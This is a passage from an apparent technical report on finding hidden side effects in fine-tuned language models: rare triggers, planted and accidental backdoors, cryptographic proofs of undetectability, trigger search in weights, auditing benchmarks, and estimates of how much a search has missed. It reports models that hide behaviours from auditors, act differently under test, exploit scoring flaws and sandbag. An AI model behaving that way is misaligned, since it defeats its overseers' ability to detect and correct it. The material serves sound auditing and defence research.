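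None of the methods detects a separate cause of the behaviour that is absent from the sampled prompts. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁹ and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁸. The Gumbel method then estimates that the highest elicitation probability among 10 million prompts is about 1 in 100,000. If one prompt in 10 million contains a trigger that makes the behaviour certain, the true figure is 100,000 times higher. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that prompt. The other prompts may have the same elicitation probabilities whether or not the trigger exists, so sampling more answers to them or fitting the line more carefully would not expose the error.

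## Behaviours that appear only when a rare trigger is present

A *trigger* is a feature of the input or situation that must be present for a behaviour to appear. In the extreme case, the elicitation probability is 1 on every input that contains the trigger and 0 on every other input. If a share t of expected use contains the trigger, the average rate of the behaviour is also t. The rule of three still bounds this rate, but sampling more answers to the same inputs no longer helps.

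Suppose a tester draws n inputs and samples m answers to each. A behaviour with the same low probability q on every input appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(nm). A behaviour that appears always and only when a trigger is present has probability 1 − (1 − t)^n of appearing at least once, where t is the probability that an input contains the trigger. Sampling more answers to each input does not raise this second probability. The table compares the two probabilities when q and t are both 1 in 100,000.

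| Test | Chance of seeing a behaviour that is equally rare on every input | Chance of seeing a behaviour that is certain on 1 in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, one answer each | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 inputs, 1,000 answers each | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 inputs, one answer each | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Amplification does not help either, because without the trigger there may be no difference between the two models to amplify.

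A low average rate of the behaviour does not protect against a user who knows the trigger and types it every time. Signs that a conversation is a test can also act as a trigger, in which case the model behaves differently in tests than in normal use.

### The number of possible triggers

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 50,257⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token phrases. A tester can check many of them in one long prompt, because each additional token completes a new five-token phrase. The table is based on the assumptions that the trigger works anywhere in the prompt and that the tester can process a million tokens per second.

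| Length of the trigger | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,257 | under a second |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.2 × 10²³ | 10 billion years |

Knowing something about the trigger makes the search much shorter. If testers know that it is five words from a list of the thousand most common, there are 10¹⁵ candidates, and a thousand such machines could try them all in under two weeks. A trigger can also be much broader than a phrase. If any mention of the sea sets off the behaviour, a tester may discover the behaviour by accident.

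### Side effects confined to a context

Emergent misalignment depended on context even in the earliest experiments. Dubiński and colleagues recount that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts evoked coding. Betley's team also trained models to misbehave only when a chosen trigger was present. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses a similar design, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations that each contain risky financial advice and a trigger in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's text). With the trigger present, about 62% of answers to general questions outside finance were misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning did not reliably confine the misalignment to prompts containing the trigger, but a variant that preserved the model's default persona largely did.

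In those experiments, somebody chose the trigger, but Dubiński and colleagues show that one can also arise unintentionally when only some of the training examples are bad. In one of their datasets, every fish recipe contains a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes are normal. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% fish recipes and then asked it pairs of questions, such as how to make a quick buck and how to do so in the maritime industry. None of the answers to the plain versions were misaligned. For three sea-related versions that the team singled out, 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model was as accurate on TruthfulQA as before.

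Suppose 1 in 500 real questions is about the sea, and 5% of the answers to these are misaligned. Misaligned answers then make up 1 in 10,000 overall, so a tester who samples questions from expected use needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. A tester who already suspects that the sea is the trigger can ask only about the sea, and needs about 60 answers for the same chance.

The team used insecure code in several of its other experiments. In some, it mixed the code with harmless conversations. In one, it trained on harmless conversations afterwards, and in another it reused the requests that asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

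| Training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mix | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Answer as a Python string | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
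| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class and a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |

Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, but the coding cue raised it to 25%. Mixing in 10% harmless data was therefore enough to make the effect almost undetectable with the questions that had originally revealed it. The evidence for the model with 10,000 later conversations is thinner, because 0.41% corresponds to about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs).

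The last row changes how to interpret the control in which Betley's team found no misalignment after training on code requested for educational purposes. In GPT-4.1, misalignment did appear after this training, but only with a cue that resembled the training requests. GPT-4o, the main model in the original experiments, showed only 0.3% misalignment with the same cue, so the original finding holds up better for that model.

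A version trained on more bad data can show a lower rate of bad behaviour on a given question, so its rate cannot be treated as an upper limit for versions trained on less. The average rate with the coding cue rose with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, however, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and repeated training runs indicated that this was not noise.

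These experiments are all small and artificial, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from a more realistic setting. In 2025, MacDiarmid's team studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the resulting misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

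A possible explanation is that fine-tuning both shifts the model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular features, such as code templates. Harmless data counteracts the general shift but does little to change the model's learned behaviour in contexts that the data doesn't include. This hypothesis fits the results for both the recipes and the code.

### Triggers that were never in the training data

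An auditor who has the training data may still be unable to find every trigger in it. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues described *inductive backdoors*, in which a model learns a trigger that is absent from its training data by generalising from that data. One of their other datasets does contain its trigger, which is a request for the answer in an unusual format. It has 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions that include this request, with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format.

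Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that makes the unwanted behaviour look requested so that the model does not adopt it generally. Their prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They then asked ten trained models for their names, 1,000 times per system prompt and always with the unusual format.

Without a system prompt, four models trained with inoculation never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% after training without inoculation. The rest of the analysis excluded one model in which the inoculation had failed. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts that had not occurred in training also triggered the behaviour. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. Even when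 instructed never to adopt an unexpected character, the models called themselves Hitler at a substantial rate.

A different inoculation prompt gave a much narrower trigger, and only system prompts very similar to that prompt produced the behaviour. Even someone who knows exactly what was in the data would therefore find it hard to predict how broad a trigger will be. The behaviour also depended on the format and the system prompt together, so a tester who tried each separately could have missed most of it.

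### What cryptography proves about hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a triggered behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, but the proofs differ in what is hidden and from whom.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, but it can't learn from this how the classifier treats altered ones.

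Their definition compares two procedures, honest training and training that adds a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|P(A(honest model) = 1) − P(A(backdoored model) = 1)| ≤ negl(λ)

A test outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored, and it is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size λ. The bound negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ, as 2^(−λ) does. An efficient test therefore flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as honest ones.

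The most general result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* is that a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient tester with *black-box* access to both it and the original will find a single input on which they differ. Such a tester can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Finding an input on which the classifiers differ would require forging a digital signature, which is infeasible without the key. A tester who reads the weights may notice the backdoor, but still can't feasibly find an input that triggers it.

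With *white-box* access, the tester also sees the weights. For two kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser's team proves that no efficient tester can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the tester also has the training data. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other that a hidden pattern in random data is hard to find. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed training exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

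*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The proof needs one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which makes it impossible to efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equivalent programs. The result for language models also assumes a way to hide a message inside an ordinary-looking prompt, which the paper does not construct.

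The strongest form of undetectability comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In their setting, even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights can barely tell whether a model is backdoored. The theorem covers deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers once, under three conditions:

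- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that training leaves unchanged, and reduces n input numbers to a much smaller number m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, so small changes in their input cause small changes in the output and vice versa.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor gives the trainer a vector z that they can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. The trainer can therefore make two quite different inputs give nearly the same output, but can't choose the output freely.

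Undetectability here means that the *total variation distance* d between honest and backdoored models is small. If both kinds are equally common, the best test identifies a model correctly with probability ½ + d/2. The theorem bounds d by √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the bound is 0.1, so the best test would be right at most about 55% of the time. The trainer's advantage in finding such pairs of inputs grows with 2^(n/m), which is 2¹⁰⁰ in this example, although other factors in the formula reduce the advantage.

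Bogdanov and colleagues note that exhaustive search would find z and so remove the trainer's advantage. The advantage therefore depends on limited computing power and the assumed hardness of lattice problems. Each of the n entries of z is +1 or −1, so for n = 10,000 the search covers 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, vectors. Even a successful search would not prove tampering, because honestly trained networks of this type also give nearly identical outputs for some pairs of distant inputs.

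| Work | Models covered | Tester's access | Who fails to detect the backdoor | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Queries to both models | Any efficient tester | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Any efficient tester | Hard lattice problems, or hard-to-find patterns in random data |
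| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Weights | Any efficient tester | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, plus hidden messages for language models |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks under the three conditions | Weights | Any tester, apart from a small advantage | None for undetectability, hard lattice problems to keep z secret |

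The theorems are less alarming for present systems than they may look in this table. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can alter inputs more effectively than the key's owner. They also call the obfuscation needed for the 2024 result far from practical, and note that the result requires even honest models to contain obfuscated programs. Their demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance. They left the exact distance for future work and suggest that detection may still be infeasible in practice when the statistical guarantee fails.

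### How far the theorems apply to accidental side effects

The black-box theorem applies directly to a buyer who receives a model from an untrusted supplier and can only query it. No feasible set of queries can certify every possible model. Owning the original model does not help, because the theorem already covers testers who can query it. The buyer can therefore rely on a clean result only by trusting that the supplier did not design the change to evade the test.

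The theorems show that a malicious trainer can hide a trigger, but most side effects have no such designer, and the theorems don't show that ordinary fine-tuning tends to hide triggers. The fish cue came from a pattern that anyone could see in the recipes, and nobody chose it for being hard to find. The white-box results also don't cover ordinary language models. A typical one starts with a learned table of token vectors rather than a frozen random matrix, and its developer does not obfuscate it in the sense the 2024 proof requires.

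A developer who audits their own fine-tuning also has more information than the testers in the theorems. They have the weights from before and after fine-tuning, the training data and the random numbers used, so they can repeat the training. An auditor who does not trust the developer could ask for a proof that the training ran as prescribed, as long as the proof also covers the random numbers. Repeating the training rules out a secret change to the procedure, but it does not reveal what the model will do on an untested input, and the correct procedure can itself produce an accidental trigger.

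### Looking for triggers in the weights and the data

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how an auditor who has the original weights can look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method scores every token using the difference between the suspect and original weights, then compares the scores with those from a set of clean fine-tuned models. The highest-scoring token often belonged to the trigger, out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens in most experiments and 151,665 in the largest. The researchers fixed the procedure in writing before applying it to new triggers and two new model designs.

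Knowing one token of a five-token phrase is not enough to find the phrase by brute force, since the other four still have 6.4 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations with GPT-2's vocabulary. But if those four were among the hundred highest-scoring tokens, there would be 5 × 100⁴, or 500 million, phrases to try, which would take under an hour at the speed assumed above.

The researchers also built attacks against their own method. A trainer who knows which score the method uses can suppress that score during training without weakening the backdoor. This matters less for accidental side effects, which nobody is trying to hide. A bigger problem for accidental side effects may be that the trigger isn't a token. The fish model responded to mentions of a maritime industry and a fishing trip, so many words may each contribute a little to its trigger.

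However, a broad trigger is easier to find by testing. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers planted in models fine-tuned through a small set of additional weights. One trigger was a citation of an RFC, a type of numbered document that defines internet standards. The model also reacted to related citations it had not seen in training, so a tester with a general set of citations could notice odd behaviour. The other trigger was less reliable, with an average success rate of 79% instead of 100%, but the model reacted only to close variants of it. The less reliable backdoor was therefore harder to find for a tester who didn't know the trigger. Goodfire's amplification test likewise worked only because the model sometimes produced the hidden phrase when the marker word was absent.

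Detection might work without knowledge of the trigger if all backdoors left similar traces inside the network. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for a common mechanism across different triggers, behaviours and model families, including backdoors inserted by editing the weights. All of these backdoors were planted deliberately, through training or editing aimed at the triggered behaviour, so detecting them would not show whether triggered behaviour that arises by accident leaves the same traces.

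The training data is probably the best place to start looking for accidental triggers. Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who doesn't know the bad data is unlikely to guess the triggers, and that searching for them exhaustively may not be practical. They mention SURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues that uses the structure of the training data to look for unintended behaviours. An auditor could also list the data's recurring topics, formats and instructions, and add each one to a fixed set of questions.

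Testing one cue with eight questions and 100 answers to each takes 800 answers. This sample has a 96% chance of showing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs at an average rate of 0.41%, the rate that the coding cue produced after training on 10,000 harmless conversations. The number of answers needed grows quickly if the behaviour appears only when several cues occur together, as in the Hitler experiment.

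| Cues tested from a list of 100 | Combinations | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 | 80,000 |
| In pairs | 4,950 | 4 million |
| In threes | 161,700 | 129 million |

Even testing every combination of three cues from the auditor's list is feasible for a large developer, unlike testing every possible five-token phrase. But the search misses any cue that isn't on the list, such as one that the auditor didn't recognise as a feature of the data or one that the model generalised to in an unexpected way.

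### Removing a trigger without finding it

A developer who can't find a trigger may still be able to disable it, for instance by training the model further. The evidence that this works is mixed. In the experiment with 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41% of answers with the coding cue were still misaligned after later training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviours that, under some conditions, survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. In an extreme case, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be converted into an equivalent one, a single layer deeper, that the usual training method leaves unchanged. But an auditor who tried to train such a network would notice that its weights weren't changing.

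The same paper proposes *smoothing*, which can be used without knowing whether a backdoor exists. The user adds random noise to an input several times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and averages the results. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same output, so a slight alteration can no longer flip the decision. More noise protects against larger alterations but makes the classifier less accurate. A malicious trainer who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that changes the input by more than the noise does. Kalavasis and colleagues also say that their attacks could be adapted to withstand the defences they discuss.

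A comparable step for a language model would be to reword each message before the model receives it. If each token had an independent 30% chance of being replaced, a trigger of five exact tokens would survive about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Rewording would do little against a trigger that is a topic, such as the sea, because a faithful rewording keeps the topic.

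## Estimating how much a search has missed

A list of six side effects could come from a search that found six of seven or one that found six of sixty. The list alone doesn't show which, so testers must also measure how well the search finds side effects.

### Planting known side effects

A tester can copy the changed model, give each copy one extra side effect, and run the search without telling the searchers what to look for. Suppose the search finds 12 of 20 planted side effects, a detection rate of 60%. If it also found six real ones in the changed model, the estimated total is 6/0.6 = 10, so about four remain. With only 20 planted side effects, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, which puts the total between about 7 and 17.

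Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas in a test of this kind, and their method recovered all of them. The team ran each persona four times, but if each counts only once, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 8% on the share of such personas that the method would miss.

The personas were easy to detect, though. The team chose ones that show clearly in free text, and counted a run as a success if at least one of up to 35 descriptions matched. The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.59 for those that passed in the Harry Potter model. The judge scored 80 answers per description in the persona test. With that many answers, the most lenient AUC threshold is about 0.61, so most differences as weak as those in the Harry Potter model would have failed the statistical test. Detecting a change is also easier than identifying it. Almost all of the descriptions passed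 the test, but about a third did not match the planted persona and typically described related, vaguer traits.

Auditing exercises on model organisms are harder when the trainers have also taught the model to hide its behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and three of the teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. In another exercise that year, auditors who had only the models' answers could not identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

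People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which produced 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

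| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A helper model writes varied beginnings of answers for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| A helper model sets up varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes varied plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

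Some tools made the auditor perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. In another case, the transcripts plainly showed a model's replies growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the auditor identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Repeating a search therefore helps less than the average suggests. If every behaviour had a 35.5% chance of discovery per run, five runs would find 89% of them on average. If a behaviour has a 1 in 16 chance per run, five runs have only a 28% chance of finding it.

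### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

A detection rate for planted side effects applies to real ones only if both are equally hard to find. Even within *AuditBench*, the rate depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and received the stricter training.

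A simple comparison of probabilities can expose many planted behaviours. The *perplexity* of a text of T tokens measures how improbable the text is under a model:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/5, the text's perplexity under that model is 5. In *perplexity differencing*, an auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary text and has the model organism continue each for up to 100 tokens. The auditor then computes each continuation's perplexity under the organism and under the original model, and reads the continuations with the largest gap between the two. A continuation with a perplexity of 2 under the organism and 40 under the original would rank near the top.

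Researchers tried this on 76 publicly available model organisms. In the vast majority, the top-ranked continuations revealed the planted behaviour, even though the openings were unrelated to it. Models with backdoors often produced the hidden behaviour without the trigger. An *AuditBench* auditor given the top-ranked continuations had an average success rate of 73%. The method failed on some organisms, including models trained to underperform on purpose. A behaviour that appears after three random tokens is also a poor proxy for one that appears only in questions about the sea.

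Planting can leave traces in the activations too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms. For each one, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then translated the result into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". An auditor with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's broad aim as one that could only chat with the models. They warn that such organisms may not be realistic proxies for broader fine-tuning.

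In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how the planting method affects a search. They planted three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts, in small models in different ways, and matched how often the models showed each quirk. One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for models trained on the quirk directly, but in 16.3% for models that had learned it from another model's answers. The rate was 5.6% where that other model had learned the quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A tester who measures a search's success rate with one planting method could therefore misjudge its rate with another by a factor of seven, even when the models show the quirk about equally often.

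Making the plants more realistic is not straightforward. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to very uniform training data, and found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracle's success rate fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

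Planting a behaviour crudely can even make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the quirky models with the *logit lens*, which translates activations inside the network into words. The quirk tended to be easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A model damaged by training may also be unable to explain its decisions to an auditor.

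So the size of the bias is unknown, and even its direction may depend on the tool. A cautious tester would plant each side effect in several ways and use the lowest detection rate. The inconspicuous datasets of Ye and colleagues may help with this.

### Kinds of difference seen only once

A tester can also use the search results alone to estimate what the search missed. Ecologists do this when they use a sample of an area's animals to estimate how many species live there. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on millions of randomly altered inputs. It treats each input as an animal and the path the input takes through the code as the animal's species. For a changed model, a species would be a kind of difference from the original.

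The estimate relies on the kinds that have turned up exactly once. Suppose that kind i appears in a comparison with probability pᵢ. After n independent comparisons, the chance that it is still unseen is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of new kinds in the next comparison is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum as above. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability of seeing a new kind is therefore f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once.

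Suppose 12 kinds of difference each appear exactly once in 10,000 comparisons. The next comparison then has about a 0.12% chance (12/10,000) of showing a new kind, so the tester can expect to find one after about 830 more comparisons. If each comparison cost nine cents, as a description does in the method of Pope and colleagues, finding the next new kind would cost about $75.

The *Chao1 estimator* gives a minimum for the number of kinds still unseen. With f₂ for the number of kinds seen twice, it is

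(n − 1)/n · f₁²/(2f₂)

which comes to 144/12, or about 12, in the example. If all kinds are equally common, the formula gives their expected number and not just a minimum. If some are much rarer than others, the true number can be far higher. A thousand additional kinds that each appear once in a billion comparisons would almost certainly leave f₁ and f₂ unchanged.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that an undiscovered error in a program counts as an undiscovered species, so if a campaign has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. For a harm that a judge can recognise, the rule of three gives a tighter limit, since 10,000 comparisons without that harm put its rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Good-Turing has the advantage of including kinds of difference that nobody thought to name, but its figure of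 0.12% is a best estimate and not a 95% bound.

Böhme's example is a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, a library for handling images. The totals in the first two rows come from the Chao1 formula.

| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input shows a new path | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 5,200 |
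| 1 week | 5,392 | | | | 5,408 |

Chao1 is supposed to give a minimum, but its estimate after 12 hours was probably almost 1,000 paths too high. One possible reason is that the formulas assume a fixed input distribution, but this fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has found. Böhme blames the same adaptation for a failed forecast that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the code at 15 minutes, when it actually reached 83.3%. An auditor who follows up on promising prompts changes the distribution in a similar way, so the estimates should use only prompts drawn at random.

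For language models, the most serious problem may be false alarms. Two sampled answers can differ by chance, and a judge that wrongly reports a difference in 1 of 1,000 comparisons produces about ten false reports in 10,000. If each looks like a new kind, 10 of the 12 kinds seen once are not real. Without them, the estimated chance of a new kind is 0.02%, and the estimated minimum number of unseen kinds is less than one. The tester should therefore repeat every comparison that produced a kind seen only once.

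The results also depend on what counts as the same kind. Suppose a judge words one common difference in ten ways and the tester counts each wording as a separate kind. Then f₁ rises from 12 to 22, and the minimum number of unseen kinds rises from 12 to 40. Broad categories such as "worse tone" have the opposite effect and can make a search look complete when it isn't.

Even with perfect judging, the estimates cover only what the search can reach. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. A tester who keeps asking the library assistant the same 200 common questions will eventually see every kind of difference they can reveal many times. Both estimates then fall to zero, whatever the assistant does with other questions.

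Even within that reach, small estimates can be far off. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about how common the different kinds are, the relative error of Good-Turing need not shrink as the sample grows. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an alternative designed to have less bias. All of these methods are hard to check because nobody can work out how many paths are reachable in real programs, a problem that *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) tries to address. Nobody knows the number of side effects in a real changed model either.

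### Comparing two independent searches

If two teams search the same model separately, the overlap between their results shows how thorough they were. Suppose one team finds 20 side effects and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20. If it also found half of all side effects, there are 30 in total. In general,

estimated total = n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each team and m is the overlap. Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 side effects, so about five are missing. The standard error of the total is about 3.4, so it could plausibly be as high as 36.

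| Side effects in common | Known to at least one team | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 34 | 300 | 266 |

The last row is little more than a warning that both searches were poor, because one more shared side effect would halve the estimate.

The formula assumes that a side effect found by one team is no easier for the other team to find than the rest. In practice, some side effects are easier for every team to find. Suppose there are 40, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any of the 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 subtle ones. Each team finds 20 on average, and the expected overlap is 20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 16.4. The estimated total is then 400/16.4, or about 24, and together the teams have already found almost 24. They would conclude that they had found nearly everything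 when about 16 remained unfound.

If both teams use the same prompt bank or the same judge, they will both miss any side effect that it misses, and the overlap between their results will not reveal this. The teams should therefore use different prompts, judges and methods. If they specialise too much, however, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. In *AuditBench*, for example, adding the transcripts of test conversations raised the auditor's success at spotting deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered it for animal welfare from 60 to 37. The estimate is also too high when the teams describe the same side effect so differently that nobody recognises the match.

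### Updating on a clean search

If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes 0 · 0/0 and gives no estimate. The tester can still use a detection rate from planted side effects, together with a prior probability that the intervention caused a side effect. Let π be this prior probability and s the probability that the search would find the side effect if it existed. If the tester has ruled out false alarms, Bayes' theorem gives

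P(side effect | clean search) = π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If a model has a 30% prior chance of having a side effect, and the search has a 60% chance of detecting it, a model that passes the search still has about a 15% chance of having one. In 100 such cases, 30 models would have a side effect and the search would miss it in 12 of them. The other 70 models would also pass, so 12 of the 82 clean results would be wrong.

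| Prior probability of a side effect | After a clean search with 20% detection | With 60% detection | With 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 76% | 62% | 29% |

If a weak search finds nothing, the probability of a side effect stays close to the prior. Uncertainty about the detection rate also makes this remaining probability uncertain. If the 60% rate comes from finding 12 of 20 planted side effects, its interval of 36% to 81% puts the remaining probability between 8% and 22%, even if the 30% prior is right and real side effects are as easy to find as planted ones.

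A second search that has the same detection rate and also finds nothing would lower the 15% probability to about 6%, but only if it is as likely to detect side effects the first search missed as any others. If both searches can detect the same 60% of possible side effects and neither can detect the other 40%, the probability stays at 15%.

A single search would need a detection rate of almost 98% to get from 30% to 1%. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, the tester would have to plant about 125 different side effects and find every one.

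## Limiting side effects through the design of the intervention

A search for side effects examines a model after it has been changed. A developer who has not yet made the change can also choose a design that keeps the changed model identical or close to the original by construction. Some designs bound how much any behaviour can change, including behaviours nobody has thought of, and a few do so for every input.

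### Interventions that act only when a condition is met

Ordinary steering adds a vector to the activations whatever the user types, so it affects inputs that need no correction. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* gives an example with a 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, in which steering a model to admit that a problem was unsolvable also made it give up on many problems it could solve. The remedy is a *gate*, a test that decides whether the intervention acts at all. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute

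h′ = h + f(s) · α · v

where h is the activation, v a vector that makes the model refuse, and α the steering strength. The score s measures how well h aligns with a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The gate f(s) is 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

While the gate is shut, the original and the changed model do exactly the same computation. Let both draw their tokens with the same random numbers. They then write the same text until the gate opens, so their answers can differ only if it opens at some point. If g is the probability that it does on a given input, then for any behaviour

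|q₂ − q₁| ≤ g

where q₁ and q₂ are the elicitation probabilities in the original and the changed model. The same holds for averages over expected use. Nobody has to name the behaviour or build a judge for it, because a program can log every opening. If the gate stays shut on n random inputs, the rule of three bounds the change in all behaviours at once.

Lee and colleagues tested their gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the share that three of their models refused.

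| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, gated steering | Harmless, original | Harmless, gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
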